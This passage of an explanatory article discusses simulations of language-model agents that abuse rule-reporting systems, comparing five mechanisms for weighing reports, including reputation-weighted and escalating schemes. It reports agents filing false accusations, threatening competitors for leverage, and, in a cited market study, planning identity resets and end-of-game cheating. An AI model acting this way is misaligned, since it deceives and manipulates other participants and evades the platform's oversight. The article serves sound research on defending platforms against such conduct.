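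The chatbots may also have picked up the idea from their instructions. In early trials they rarely reported anyone, so the researchers added a sentence reminding them to think about both how to improve their standing and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Good agents received the same reminder and seldom abused reporting, but mentioning the two together could have encouraged the bad agents to do so.

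Bad agents used reports to pressure others even before filing them. Some marketers privately asked other agents to report a third agent, and some fishers threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them. A count of false reports doesn't capture this pressure.

The fishery's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the finetuned agents with agents prompted to win at any cost. Removing every reported agent then worked slightly worse than removing agents at random.

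### Five ways to handle a report

The researchers compared five mechanisms that all impose the same penalty, permanent removal, but differ in how they decide whether a report justifies it.

1. **Naive** removes every reported agent.
2. **Checked** first asks a small language model to compare the target's recent actions with the rules. It removes the target only if this checker is confident that there was a violation.
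3. **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report.
4. **RepVote** gives each agent a reliability score based on its earlier reports. When an agent files a report, its reliability counts towards a suspicion score for the target. The checker examines the target only once that score is high enough.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers an agent's reliability by a larger and larger amount for each false report.

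The checker has less than 1% as many parameters as the agents' own model, because running a large model on every report would take too much compute. RepVote and EscRepVote save some of that compute by ignoring accusations from agents with poor records until enough of those accusations accumulate.

An agent's reliability $\rho$ depends on $v$, the number of its reports that the checker upheld, and $f$, the number that it rejected:

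$$\rho=\frac{\alpha+v}{\alpha+\beta+v+\phi(f)}$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, a new agent starts at 2/3. The suspicion score needed for a check is also 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. The function $\phi$ sets how heavily false reports count. RepVote uses symmetric updates, $\phi=f$, so a false report counts as much as a valid one. Asymmetric updates make every false report count $k$ times as much. Under EscRepVote's escalating updates, the $j$-th false report counts $k \times j$ times as much, which gives

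$$\phi(f)=k(1+2+\dots+f)=\frac{k f(f+1)}{2}$$

The researchers mostly set $k$ to 3, so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows what happens to an agent with 10 valid reports and 10 false ones.

| Updates | What 10 false reports count as | Reliability | Reports at that reliability needed for a check | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
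| Symmetric | 10 | 0.52 | 2 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 30 | 0.28 | 3 | 60 |
| Escalating | 165 | 0.07 | 10 | 330 |

An agent can report the same target only once a round. An agent with a reliability of 0.07 would need ten of the 15 rounds to get one target checked without help from others.

The last column matters because an agent could file accurate reports to build trust and then use that trust to pass off false ones. Under symmetric updates, it can keep a newcomer's reliability indefinitely if no more than a third of its reports are false. Under asymmetric updates, the limit is one in seven. Under escalating updates, no fixed proportion of false reports is sustainable, because the penalty for false reports grows faster than the credit for valid ones. Out of 300 reports, a careful liar could make 100 false ones under symmetric updates, 42 under asymmetric ones and 9 under escalating ones without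 falling below its starting reliability.

### Which mechanism worked

The researchers tested each mechanism in the three settings against four kinds of bad agent. They finetuned one kind and gave each of the others a different prompt: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that they could use the rules to get rid of competitors, or a direct instruction to report competitors.

As a simulation runs, a mechanism removes more violators but also more innocent agents. The scores below measure how well it separates the two. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The best score in each row is bold.

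| Setting and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, direct instruction | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
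| Chatbots, win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, direct instruction | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, direct instruction | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

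EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 rows and never scored below 1.77. Its checker did less work than under Checked in eight of the rows. But Backfire had the best score in five of the six rows where the prompts encouraged false reports, sometimes by a wide margin. With chatbots under direct instruction, Backfire scored 6.83 and EscRepVote scored 1.83.

Backfire works well against agents that file many false reports because each false report is likely to get the agent removed. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report. It can remove a liar only after another agent reports it for breaking a different rule, so an agent that followed every other rule could file false reports indefinitely, though they would have less and less effect.

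Backfire can penalize honest reporters, because both they and the checker make mistakes. If the checker rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports and the agent files one report a round, the agent's chance of surviving all 15 rounds is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. Expulsion after a single false accusation has the same problem, except that here an honest agent puts itself at risk by helping to enforce the rules. The safest choice would be never to report anyone. In the finetuned chatbot row, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than random removal and the lowest score in the table.

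A platform that knew it faced deliberate liars could therefore reasonably choose Backfire. EscRepVote makes more sense when the platform doesn't know who its users are, which is probably the usual case.

### How much of this is due to escalation

EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 rows, but the comparison can't show which of EscRepVote's two changes to RepVote helped. EscRepVote counts even the first false report more heavily than a valid one, and it increases that weight with each false report.

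Another test ran EscRepVote with $k=1$, so that the first false report counts the same as a valid one and only later false reports count more. This is the closest these experiments come to testing graduation alone. The researchers tried it in nine of the 12 combinations, leaving out the direct instruction, and it did better than RepVote in six. This slightly favours escalation, but the scores vary a good deal by chance, and the $k=1$ results come from four runs per combination, compared with eight in the main table. For finetuned marketers, the ordinary version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four.

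Increasing $k$ gave no clear pattern either. A value of 3 did best in six of the nine combinations, and 5 or 7 did best in the others. The researchers analysed asymmetric updates without escalation in their mathematical work but didn't simulate them, so a fixed heavy discount for every false report might have done as well as escalation over 15 rounds. The mathematical advantage of escalation is clearest over hundreds of reports, more than these agents usually had time to file.

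### A discount on the reporter's word

Ostrom's villagers imposed harsher penalties on repeat offenders. Under EscRepVote, the platform instead gives a repeat offender's reports less and less weight. The platform didn't tell agents how reliable it considered them or how it calculated this, so the discount mainly limited the effect of false reports rather than deterring them. Agents that knew about the discount might have lied less, or might have become better at building up trust before lying, but the researchers didn't test either possibility.

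This is good evidence for using an agent's record to decide how far to trust it. It doesn't support starting with warnings for the violations themselves, because every mechanism permanently removed a violator after one successful report. EscRepVote combines a strict penalty for breaking the rules with a graduated response to unreliable evidence. These work well together because a platform can reasonably use strict penalties only if false reports rarely lead to them. The researchers suggest trying rate limits and temporary suspensions instead of removal, which might reduce the damage from mistakes but also weaken the incentive to follow the rules.

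European law takes a similar approach to people who abuse reporting systems, but it requires a warning first. Legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* reproduces the rules on misuse from the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). A platform must warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Users who frequently post manifestly illegal content also get a warning, followed by a suspension of the service. The law therefore escalates sanctions against both reporters and posters, whereas EscRepVote escalates them only against reporters.

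A warning could help an honest reporter who has misunderstood a rule. It is less useful with a liar, who already knows the report is false. EscRepVote can start discounting a liar's reports without a warning.

### Earning a larger voice on X

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, already adjusts how much AI agents can say according to their records. AI writers propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and human contributors rate them. As Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain, a writer's daily quota depends mainly on its hit rate:

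$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{helpful notes}-\text{unhelpful notes}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

Suppose raters find 15 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 80. Its hit rate is 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. If it raises the rate to 20%, it can publish 500 a day, the maximum. A new writer first has to pass automated quality checks on 50 notes before raters see any of its work. This requirement is an example of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 13 didn't submit enough notes and 5 failed a quality check.

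A human contributor can also lose the right to write notes. In 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch, Twitter announced that it would lower the scores of people whose notes raters repeatedly found unhelpful, and might temporarily lock them out.

Data from the first seven months of AI writing are consistent with a quota that limits how much poor writers publish. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 24 active AI accounts. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found at least 86% helpful for each of the seven busiest accounts, compared with 68.5% for human writers overall. Only two AI accounts scored below the human average, at 32% and 46%, and they wrote just 101 and 217 notes. The quota may have limited the damage from poor writers, but their operators could also have lost interest, and there is no comparison without a quota.

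Community Notes has a defence that agent platforms could copy, though it isn't a direct test of false reporting because a writer can't use it to remove a competitor. A note appears widely only if contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful, so a group can't promote a note with only its own members' support. An agent platform could similarly require a report to have support from an agent that gains nothing from the target's removal. The July simulations paper makes a related suggestion, which is to give a report against a direct rival a different weight from one against a distant agent. This would be difficult in the paper's marketing contest, where every agent competes with every other.

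### Mistakes over a longer period

Under escalation, even an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes will eventually lose its credibility, because EscRepVote never stops counting past false reports. Fifteen rounds are too short to show this effect. The table shows the reliability of an agent whose reports are valid 95% of the time.

| Reports filed | False reports | Reliability with escalating updates | Reliability with symmetric updates |
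|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

After 200 reports, this accurate reporter counts for less than a newcomer. The rule that stops a liar from building up credit also keeps an honest agent's old errors counting against it. Letting old reports expire would mostly fix this. If only the latest 100 counted, the agent would stay at about 0.68, but a patient liar could lie again with a clean record each time its old lies expired.

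The checker's errors make the problem worse, because a valid report that it rejects counts as false. An agent with 16 reports upheld and 4 rejected would have a reliability of 0.37, even if all 20 were true. The platform could let agents appeal rejected reports, or have a stronger model recheck a sample of them.

Escalation also gives discredited agents a reason to return under a new name. A single false report lowers a newcomer's reliability from 0.67 to 0.33, and a new account restores it immediately. The simulated agents couldn't register again, but language models seem to consider it when they can. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined sellers in a simulated online market that relied only on reputation. Without instructions to manipulate the system, 63% showed an intention to reset their identities, and all of them planned to cheat near the end, when a bad reputation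 would no longer matter. The researchers detected these intentions by questioning the agents, so the figures don't show how many would have followed through.

One remedy would be to set a newcomer's starting reliability too low for its report alone to trigger a check. Until the newcomer had a record, its reports would need support from someone else. Like other requirements imposed on newcomers, this would also burden honest ones, whose reports would be easier to ignore when they were the only witnesses.

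The simulations simplify other things that would matter on a real platform. Each agent counted as either a violator or not for the whole run, so an agent that posted one misleading advertisement was in the same category as one that lied in every round. Another language model decided which agents had broken a rule, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more thorough AI judge found. The researchers also assumed that bad agents wouldn't try to manipulate this checker. A reliability score also doesn't protect anyone if whoever runs the checks is dishonest, like the cheating host in CoordX World.

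Even an honest checker can act only on what agents choose to report. The researchers propose requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, much as Nagaike made its eligible men take turns as detectives. They also suggest a small bonus for reports that prove accurate. Accusers in Castellón had such a bonus, which gave them a reason to make false accusations as well as to report real thefts.
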